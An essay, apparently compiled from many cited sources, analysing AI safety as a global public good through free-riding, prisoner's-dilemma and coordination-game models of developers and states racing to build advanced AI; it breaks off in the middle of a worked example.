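# Free-riding and public goods problems in the cooperative development of safe AI

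## Safe AI as a public good

A small number of companies, and possibly some governments, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). An unsafe AI could harm people far beyond its developer and customers. If every developer takes care, everyone escapes that harm, including those who did nothing to prevent it. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect self-interested parties to supply too little of it.

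*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, describes in detail how this problem can arise among AI companies. It argues that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer.

### Public goods and free riders

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that keeping others from enjoying it is impossible or too expensive, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show. People can watch from their own backyards, so the organiser cannot charge them, and the show may never take place even if it is worth ten dollars to each of them.

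Some goods have only one of the two properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* classes a film in a cinema as a "club good", because the cinema can turn people away but one viewer does not use up the film. Fish in the sea are open to all but can run out. Technology and law can change a good's class. Radio broadcasts, for example, were public goods until digital technology allowed broadcasters to exclude people.

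Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning. If others are producing the good, I will receive it without paying, and if they aren't, my payment won't bring it about, so either way I do better by keeping my money. This reasoning is most tempting when my benefit depends mainly on what others give, my contribution costs me more than it returns to me, and my choice has little effect on theirs.

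That last condition is doubtful for frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to build the most capable models, because there are so few of them. Cullity quotes David Hume as saying that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot. Frontier developers are much closer to the two neighbours.

The free rider problem takes two forms. If nobody contributes, the good is never produced and there is nothing to free-ride on. If only some people contribute, the good exists but in too small a quantity. AI safety currently seems closer to the second case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

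Cullity distinguishes contributing by giving up resources from contributing by constraining one's own conduct, as when a factory limits its pollution. A developer can do either, by paying for research on how to control AI systems or by holding back a model that it has not finished testing.

### The public and private parts of beneficial AI

In a newspaper-style introduction to the subject, Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, calls AI itself a public good, since it could help to diagnose patients or make mines safer. On the economists' definition this is wrong for most of what AI provides. A company can refuse someone access to its model, and a government can stop the technology from leaving the country. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point to American executive orders of January 2025 on technology transfer as a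 mechanism of exclusion. "Beneficial AI" is really a bundle of several goods:

| Part of beneficial AI | Can its holder keep others out? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Safety research kept secret | Yes | No | Club |
| Access to a model | Yes | Only when computing power is short | Mostly club |
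| Profit from a share of the market | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Military advantage over a rival | Yes | Yes | Private |

Developers compete for what is listed in the lower rows of this table because they keep whatever they win there. The top row earns them very little. According to Blomquist and colleagues, a company bears the costs of its safety measures itself but cannot capture all of the benefits. When a company moves an engineer from safety testing to product development, it therefore gains something it can sell, while the loss of protection falls mostly on outsiders.

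States face a similar incentive. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, considered a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A government that controlled such a system might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies. Other governments would anticipate this and might race to develop superintelligence first. Grace also noted that safe AI has several components. A single country's best effort could supply some of them, while others require restraint from every country.

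Safety is partly a private good, since customers will pay for a product that does not fail them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. However, the provider may invest too little, because it is not paid for all the value its safety work creates further down the chain. Frontier developers are typically the providers, so safe AI may be undersupplied as a public good.

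Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a "classic free-rider problem" within the industry, in which one careless company could cause an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and turn the public against all of them. Every company would gain if all were careful, but each can cut corners and leave its competitors with most of the losses from an accident. Companies that pursue only their own profit therefore have this problem even before any harm to the public is counted.

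Some safety knowledge is harder to give away because it also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues cite interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, which can improve human oversight but also enable riskier applications. Testing protocols, procedures for responding to incidents and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several regions, likewise highlights results that developers would benefit from sharing widely.

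### Who decides and who bears the harm

Frontier developers decide how long to test a model and when to release it. Askell and colleagues mostly treat these developers as if they cared only about profit, but say that they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Companies' staff have their own views about what they are building. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists the statement among its sources.

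States write the rules that companies must follow, and may also run their own projects. Their rules can be short-lived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a 2023 American order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that this oversight ended with a change of administration. A government also has a reason to drop its precautions if it believes other countries are taking no comparable ones.

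The rest of the public has little say and bears much of the harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates whether an accused person will reoffend. Its errors hurt the accused, who did not choose the product, more than the institution that bought it. Future generations cannot penalise a company. Even where the law makes a company liable, the company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to guard against the largest disasters. The mismatch between who creates the risk and who bears it is greater across borders. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a handful of countries may create most of the risk, while the consequences reach every country. Poorer countries may also worry that safety requirements will delay their access to the technology.

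In the worst cases, though, the people making the decisions are also harmed. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, the people running AI companies and governments could not count on escaping an AI that humans had lost control of. Whether this risk gives them enough reason to cooperate depends on how they rank the possible outcomes.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

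Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, each actor does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

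The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on public goods illustrates this with two people and a radio station. The same numbers can describe two AI developers, A and B, and a safety project that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, it gets 100 − 150 = −50, while the other gets 100 without paying. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

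| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **A does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 25 by paying and 100 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets −50 by paying and 0 by not paying. A is therefore better off not paying in either case, and so is B. Neither pays and both get 0, although both would get 25 if both paid. This outcome, shown in the bottom-right cell, is the only equilibrium.

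A coordination game has several equilibria, and each actor wants to do what it expects of the others. The version that matters here is the "stag hunt", in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives it the payoffs below. Here they describe two developers who can be careful or race:

| | B is careful | B races |
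|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does best by matching B: if B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing, and if B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by being careful. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both race. Both developers prefer the careful one, but they may still end up racing if neither trusts the other. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) concludes that cooperation is easier where individual interests align with those of the group.

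### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They call AI development responsible if most people would find its risks tolerable and the evidence about those risks acceptable. Cooperating means maintaining some acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and companies can do this while still competing on product quality.

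Suppose each company in a race to develop AI would rather come first than second, and second than third. One company cuts its safety testing to move faster. This improves its expected place and worsens its rivals', so they cut their testing as well. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems. A price war has the same structure, except that the public gains from the lower prices.

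Drug companies also profit from speed, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for their failures. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers and regulators have trouble measuring it, and companies can move to another country to avoid strict rules.

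Their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, the extra gain from being first, but they concede that this may not exist. Latecomers in other industries have often done better than pioneers, partly by free-riding on the pioneers' research. The argument also simplifies by giving companies only two options, while real companies can cooperate by degrees or neglect safety without meaning to.

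Askell and colleagues also give a condition for when cooperation is rational. Let *p* be the probability that the other developer cooperates. A developer should cooperate if

*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff from cooperating alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff from defecting alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect).

In the coordination game above, being careful is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3, so a developer should be careful only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, paying is worth 75*p* − 50 and not paying is worth 100*p*. Not paying is worth more whatever the value of *p*, so paying becomes worthwhile only if the payoffs change, however much the developers trust each other.

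### What a shared fear could change

Fear of a badly built AI might change the incentives of developers and states. But even if they all share that fear, it may not make contributing to safety worthwhile for each of them individually, because each is also tempted to build AI first and to leave the safety work to others.

The temptation to be first raises the payoff from racing alone, which is 3 in the coordination game. If winning is valuable enough to raise that payoff to 5, racing beats being careful whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is still a coordination game (a "trust dilemma", in its terms), because a state that loses control of its own AI is a victim too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. That ranking depends on how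 officials weigh the danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement in papers on racing that competition undermines precautions. The main dispute in those papers is whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

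Fear of a race can encourage developers to be careful if they already trust each other a little. Suppose that in the coordination game, racing is so dangerous that if both developers do it, each gets only 1 instead of 3. If a developer thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, racing is worth 2*p* + 1 to it, and it should be careful when *p* is more than 50 per cent.

Suppose that if nobody pays for the safety project, the result is a disaster worth −100 to each developer. Paying alone, at −50, is then better than nobody paying. A participant in the forum discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* made this point about risks to human survival, arguing that someone who does far more than their share still comes out well ahead if the effort succeeds, which is not true of most shared resources. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, use the term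 "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. But a developer that expects the other to pay still does better by not paying, which gives it 100 instead of 25. By Askell and colleagues' condition, a developer should pay only if it thinks the other's chance of paying is below 40 per cent. Each therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the other pays first.

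## Whether safety depends on the best, the weakest or the combined effort

In the safety project described above, one developer's payment was enough to protect both. Some other public goods need a contribution from everyone, and others grow with each contribution. How individual efforts combine determines who can free-ride and how much damage this does.

### Three ways of combining effort

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the formula for a very different case:

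*X* = min *xᵢ*

Actor *i* contributes *xᵢ*, and everyone receives the amount *X*. For a weakest-link good, *X* = min *xᵢ*, so the smallest contribution sets the level for all. For a best-effort good, *X* = max *xᵢ*, so only the largest contribution counts. For a total-effort good, *X* is the sum of all the *xᵢ*.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' labour, total effort matters. If attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, the weakest link matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the best effort matters.

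Suppose three developers, A, B and C, put 9, 6 and 2 units of effort into safety. Each unit of safety supplied raises every developer's payoff by 3, and each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the developer that makes it by 2. The last three columns show how a developer's payoff changes if it alone adds one unit of effort.

| Rule | Safety supplied | A adds a unit | B adds a unit | C adds a unit |
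|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort (maximum) | 9 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 2 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Total effort (sum) | 17 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A developer gains 3 − 2 = 1 if its extra effort raises the amount supplied, and otherwise loses the 2 it spent. Under the best-effort rule, B and C could stop all their safety work without making anyone less safe. Under the weakest-link rule, A and B are wasting most of their effort and could cut it to 2. C gains by catching up with B, but after that neither B nor C gains by raising its effort alone. If all three were at the same level, however low, any one of them would lose by raising its effort alone, as in the earlier coordination game.

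If a unit of effort cost 4 instead of 2, no developer would gain by adding one under any of the rules, even though the three developers together would gain 9 whenever an extra unit counted.

In practice the first precautions usually achieve more than later ones, so each developer would stop at some point even if it were alone. Varian's analysis allows for this. If A, B and C would stop at levels 9, 6 and 2 respectively, then under total effort A supplies 9 and the others supply nothing, because 9 is already above the levels at which they would stop. The best-effort rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule nobody goes above 2, because C would not match a higher level, and any common level from 0 to 2 is a Nash equilibrium.

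The order of moves also matters. In Varian's weakest-link game, an actor that moves first knows that the other will match its effort up to a point, so the two reach the best equilibrium. In the total-effort game, moving first can let an actor commit to doing nothing and leave the effort to the other. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in experiments where people contributed in sequence. As theory predicted, they found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule.

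### Barrett's five classes

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applies this approach to goods that states supply to the whole world, and adds two classes: mutual-restraint goods, which require states to refrain from something, and coordination goods, which require states to act in the same way as each other. Michael Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good*, written for the research group AI Impacts, reproduces Barrett's scheme, which the table below summarizes.

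| Class | Example | Do states need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Yes, if they supply the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | In some cases | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Total effort | Limiting climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
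| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough states take part |

The eradication of smallpox shows why a weakest-link good may need shared funding. According to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, most victims lived in poor countries, but rich countries also gained because they could stop using a costly and dangerous vaccine. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and eradication depended on isolating that patient and vaccinating the people around him. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and according to the article, the world probably could not repeat the achievement now. When the weakest link is unable to contribute, penalties do not help, so other countries have to pay for the work or do it themselves.

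Mutual restraint needs no common fund, but a state that gives up a weapon loses whatever advantage it would have brought, and may suspect that others have kept theirs. States have little reason for such suspicion with a coordination good, such as a shared time standard, because a country that departs from the standard mostly inconveniences itself.

The classes also need different liability rules. For a total-effort good, Varian finds that the actor able to reduce the risk most cheaply should pay for the harm to others. Full compensation leaves the others no reason to take care, but this does not matter because one actor can do all the work. For a weakest-link good, everyone must take care, so Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Each actor also knows from the standard what to expect of the others.

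### Which class AI safety belongs to

A published alignment method, a way of making AI systems do what their developers intend, is close to a best-effort good. Once one team discovers it, others can use it without repeating the research. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as best-effort goods, and suggest concentrating resources on a few key problems of this kind.

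Preventing the release of a dangerous model depends instead on the weakest effort. If four developers hold back models that could help someone make a biological weapon and a fifth publishes one, the restraint of the four achieves little. Theft creates a similar problem, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, treats both restricting dangerous capabilities and securing models against theft as collective action problems.

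Keeping dangerous models out of circulation can be a weakest-link good when it requires security and safeguards, which take work that others can help a poorly funded developer pay for. It can be a mutual-restraint good when developers must hold back a finished model. That takes little work, but the developer may lose its lead, and it is harder for others to compensate for that. Pacing is a clear case of mutual restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 and that the heads of several rival American companies soon voiced their support.

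Testing and incident reporting are closer to total effort, since each test or report adds to what developers and regulators know. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect joint preparations for when prevention fails. Developers underinvest in these preparations for the same reason they underinvest in other shared safety work. Blomquist and colleagues also treat the development of shared standards for safety assessment as a total effort, and warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules if participation is narrow. Total effort is an imperfect fit, though, because a hundred reports of minor faults would not make up for one developer's failure to report a serious one.

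### Whether one state would solve the technical problem

Wulfsohn considers a future in which governments direct the development of superintelligence, and classes preventing any country from seizing the benefits as a mutual-restraint good. Solving the technical problems of giving the system suitable values and keeping it under control is a best-effort good when taken in isolation. Wulfsohn concludes that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve these problems "if race dynamics were not present".

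According to the Resources article, a single country would pay to deflect an asteroid on course to destroy humanity, because its own survival would be worth more than the cost. A state convinced that uncontrolled AI was equally dangerous would likewise be a "privileged group", with reason to pay for safety research alone.

However, several states could afford the research, and each would prefer another to pay. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, makes this point about best-effort goods in general, which states tend to undersupply unless they coordinate. States can also justify delay more easily with AI than with an asteroid. Astronomers could calculate when an asteroid would hit and confirm afterwards that it had missed, but experts disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is and may not be able to tell whether a proposed method would prevent it.

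Wulfsohn's claim applies only if there is no race, and Wulfsohn warns that one could easily start. States in a race might still fund safety research, since it would protect them from their own systems, but they would have less time to wait for the results. Better safety research would not necessarily end the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competing companies and assumes that danger grows in proportion to the gap between the leader's capabilities and safety. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of capabilities progress, the model still has an equilibrium in which the companies race.

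The claim is therefore plausible if it means that someone will attempt the research, but much weaker as a prediction that the world will be safe. Wulfsohn looks to treaties and norms to provide the remaining protection, with the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a model. States have kept to that taboo since 1945, even when using a weapon would have brought a military advantage. Wulfsohn attributes this partly to a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean, and thinks a similar understanding of superintelligence could support a similar taboo.

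### Why a safety method must reach the least careful developer

If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is protected, but a safety method protects people from a particular AI system only if that system's developer uses it. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) told researchers that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". People who want to misuse AI will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so improving the best-protected one does little to stop them.

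A simple formula shows how this changes the class of the good. Let *m* be the quality of the best available method and *aᵢ* the extent to which developer *i* applies it, from 0 to 1. Safety is then

*X* = *m* × min *aᵢ*

Suppose the best method has a quality of 9 and the least careful developer applies a fifth of it. Safety is then 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. Improving the method to 10 raises safety only to 2, while persuading that developer to apply two fifths of the existing method raises it to 3.6. Research is still a best-effort good, but its value depends on the weakest link, the developer who applies the least of it.

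Some evidence suggests that safety is already limited more by developers' adoption of methods than by a shortage of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. *Best practices already exist*, a 2026 forum post, goes further and argues that finding more good practices should no longer be the priority. That is a reasonable reading of the incidents so far, but it is less convincing for future systems, which may need methods that have not been invented yet.

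Research can also make adoption more likely. Gleave wants safety methods that developers would choose for their own benefit, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. No law requires the technique, but a company's product would be worse without it. A method like this raises both *m* and the lowest *aᵢ*. Developers don't have the same commercial reason to adopt methods that slow a model down or make it refuse paying customers.

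The number of developers matters too. Varian shows that when actors' costs differ, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so, because any newcomer may be the least careful. Gleave observed in late 2025 that more companies were at or near the frontier, and that models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were close behind. If safety depends on the weakest link, safeguarding only the most capable models is not enough. Gleave wants safeguards on every model above a set level of danger, though that level could rise as society becomes better prepared.

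Some protections work even if a developer is careless. Gleave doubts that safeguards can stop people from using AI for cyberattacks and recommends using AI to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Repaired software resists an attack whichever model the attacker used. Gleave puts more weight on safeguards against biological weapons, because people are much harder to "patch" than software. Cyber defence is therefore closer to a total-effort good, while protection against AI-assisted biological attacks is closer to a weakest-link good.

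### Free drivers and the unilateralist's curse

Free-riding produces too little of something that everyone wants. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) examines the opposite problem, in which a "free driver" can impose too much of something on everyone by acting alone. The paper's example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Weitzman cites an estimate that this would cost about eight billion dollars a year, which one medium-sized economy could afford even if most of the world objected.

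In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred level of cooling, any country can raise the level at no cost, and nobody can lower it, so the world gets the highest level that any country wants. If three countries of equal size prefer 2, 6 and 9, the world gets 9. A best-effort good follows the same maximum rule, but here two of the three countries get more than they wanted.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote with unequal thresholds. Suppose that a country loses 0.75 for each unit above its preferred level and 0.25 for each unit below. The three countries' combined loss is 7.5 at a level of 9, 3.75 at 6 and 2.75 at 2, so 2 is the best level for the group. Weitzman proves that, under these assumptions, a vote always selects the best level if any increase needs the support of three quarters of the voters and any decrease needs only one quarter. In the example, two of the three countries would like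 to move from 2 to 6, but this is less than three quarters, so the level stays at 2. Weitzman concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, since states have very rarely accepted binding votes of this kind.

Gleave puts the cost of a single training run for a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But once a developer has a model, publishing its weights costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. The free-driver model therefore fits the decision to release an AI model better than the decision to build one.

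A free driver gets what it wants at others' expense. Harm can also come from someone who wants what everyone else wants and has misjudged the consequences. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all care only about the common good. Each can take some action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some error. The action goes ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks it beneficial. If each has a probability *p* of making that mistake, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is

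1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten, even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this reasoning to AI companies, arguing that even purely altruistic ones would be too likely to take a harmful step if they did not coordinate.

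Penalties for free-riding would not solve this problem, because the actor who goes ahead believes it is helping. Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors share their evidence first, or defer to the group's judgement. An actor who cannot consult the others should ask what it would conclude if it were the most optimistic of them, since only then does its decision change the outcome. In one version of their model, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value of doing so at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

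The curse also works in reverse, because one mistaken pessimist can block an initiative that needs everyone's agreement, as a single permanent member can in the United Nations Security Council. Requiring every developer to approve a release would prevent some reckless releases, but also some that would have made people safer. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, defends acting alone more broadly. That defence is strongest for actions whose worst result is small or reversible, such as publishing a test that turns out to be useless, and much weaker for releasing a model that nobody can withdraw.

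### Doubts about calling AI safety a global public good

de Neufville and Baum classify collective action on AI by asking whether individual and group interests diverge, whether the goods involved are excludable or rivalrous, and whether the outcome depends on a single actor or a combination of them. Agreeing on a common AI platform is mostly a coordination problem, while a race can set each developer's interest against everyone's safety. They do not regard every race as dangerous, since some could bring useful technology sooner. They consider government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as remedies, and expect no single one of these to work for every case.

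Blomquist and colleagues use the label "global public good" more cautiously. Many tools for preventing a catastrophe are excludable, and computing power and expert staff are also rivalrous. Governments may refuse to share safety methods that also advance capabilities, and companies may present ordinary product improvements as safety work.

They also worry that if the label makes safety everybody's task, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may seem no more accountable than the rest. Developing countries objected to a similar implication in climate negotiations, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Barrett's classes partly answer this worry by showing whose conduct matters for each good. For example, a country with no frontier developers can contribute to testing, but it cannot exercise restraint on behalf of countries that have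 them.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which came before international standards in nuclear, aviation and food safety. This approach keeps responsibility clear and suits tasks that one country can complete within its own borders. It works less well for weakest-link goods, because a dangerous model released in one country can reach users in all the others before common rules exist.

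They also worry that companies required to share their safety methods may spend less on finding them and wait for a competitor's results. This is the usual problem with best-effort goods, and public funding for the research would reduce it. Public funding would not remove a developer's temptation to release first, which depends on how much the developer expects to gain from winning and how much it fears the outcome if a careless rival wins.

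## When fear of a badly built AI outweighs the wish to be first

A state or company can fear a rival's AI for two reasons. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the rival. This fear gives both sides a reason to slow down. Or the rival might keep control and use the AI to dominate others. That fear gives each side a reason to race, because the most obvious protection against a rival's AI is to have a more powerful one first.

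### Fear of lost control and fear of domination

The people who build an AI have a strong reason to stop it from harming them. If they all recognised the danger, they would isolate their systems, test them and slow down without outside pressure. On this view, a disaster would come mainly from builders overestimating their control, and the most overconfident builders would be the most dangerous. Even good judgement would not be quite enough, because most of the harm from a worldwide disaster would fall on outsiders.

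A more optimistic argument holds that competition should hardly matter if an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, because rivals should then care far more about whether the winner's AI is safe than about who wins. Suppose a developer values its own safe success at 100, a rival's safe success at 90 and extinction at 0. With an even chance of winning and no danger, the race is worth 95 to it on average. Certain victory would be worth 100, so it should accept at most a 5 per cent risk of extinction to guarantee beating its rival. But if it values the rival's success at only 20, the even chance is worth 60, and it should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent.

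Whether fear outweighs the wish to be first therefore depends on how bad a rival's safe success would be. "Safe" here means only that the AI does what its makers intend, and what one government intends may be terrible for people elsewhere. Warnings about the power of advanced AI can also backfire. A government told that an AI could topple other governments within hours may conclude that it needs one immediately, especially while experts still disagree about whether anyone could control it.

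### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this trade-off as a game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (being careful, in the terms used above) and an accelerated pace that neglects precautions (racing).

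Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either country races, both bear a cost *c*, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe. The expected payoffs to a country are:

- if both are careful, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
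- if it alone is careful, *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*
- if it alone races, (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- if both race, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

Suppose the other country is careful. By racing, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it brings the cost *c*. Now suppose the other country is racing. Both countries then bear *c* whatever the first one does, so racing still gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and adds no further cost. Racing is therefore the better choice in both cases if

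(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, it is a coordination game, in which mutual care and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria.

Let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With *c* = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first in each cell:

| *c* = 10 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
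|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 gets 66 instead of 60 by racing against a careful rival, and 50 instead of 34 by racing against a racing one. Both countries race and get 50, although they could have had 60. With *c* = 25, the payoffs become:

| *c* = 25 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
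| **Country 1 races** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

If its rival is careful, a country now does better by being careful too, getting 60 instead of the 51 it would get by racing. But if its rival races, the country still does better by racing, which gets it 35 instead of 19.

Raising *c* further would never remove this second equilibrium. Even if *c* were 1,000, a country facing a racing rival would gain 16 by racing, because in this model the first country to race has already created all the danger. But greater fear does make mutual care easier to reach. Under Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperation, a country here should be careful if it thinks its rival has more than a 16/*c* chance of being careful. That threshold is 64 per cent when *c* is 25 and 16 per cent when *c* is 100. It never reaches zero, so even two very fearful countries would need a little trust in each other.

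Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racing country added to the danger. If the extra cost is *d*, a country facing a racing rival gains 16 by joining the race but loses *d*, so mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once *d* exceeds 16. With *c* = 25 and *d* = 20, both countries get 15 if both race, while a country that stays careful against a racing rival gets 19. Each does better by being careful whatever the other does. With *c* = 10 and *d* = 20, each prefers to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of "chicken", and in equilibrium exactly one country races.

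A second country joining the race plausibly adds to the danger. Two hurried projects could have twice as many accidents as one, and each may drop more precautions when the other is close behind. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore end a race between two countries if each believes that its own decision to race makes the catastrophe noticeably more likely. The fear has much less effect if each thinks that its rival's actions already determine whether the catastrophe happens.

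The other terms in the condition are easier to change than the danger. If racing did little to improve a country's chances, so that *x* were 0.45, the gain from racing would be only 4, and even *c* = 10 would make mutual care an equilibrium. Raising *B*, for example by sharing the profits from AI, also reduces the gain. In a repeated version of the game, the countries' earnings from AI along the way also matter.

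### A loss that drops out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result about the last stage of a race, when a state must decide whether to deploy an AGI. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss to each side if it is not. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower, whose share of the value is *S*. Their payoffs are:

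Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it, so leading is better than following whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. It does affect a different one, the value above which deploying is worthwhile in itself:

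*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because a state in that range would rather deploy than follow, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 8 and the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe.

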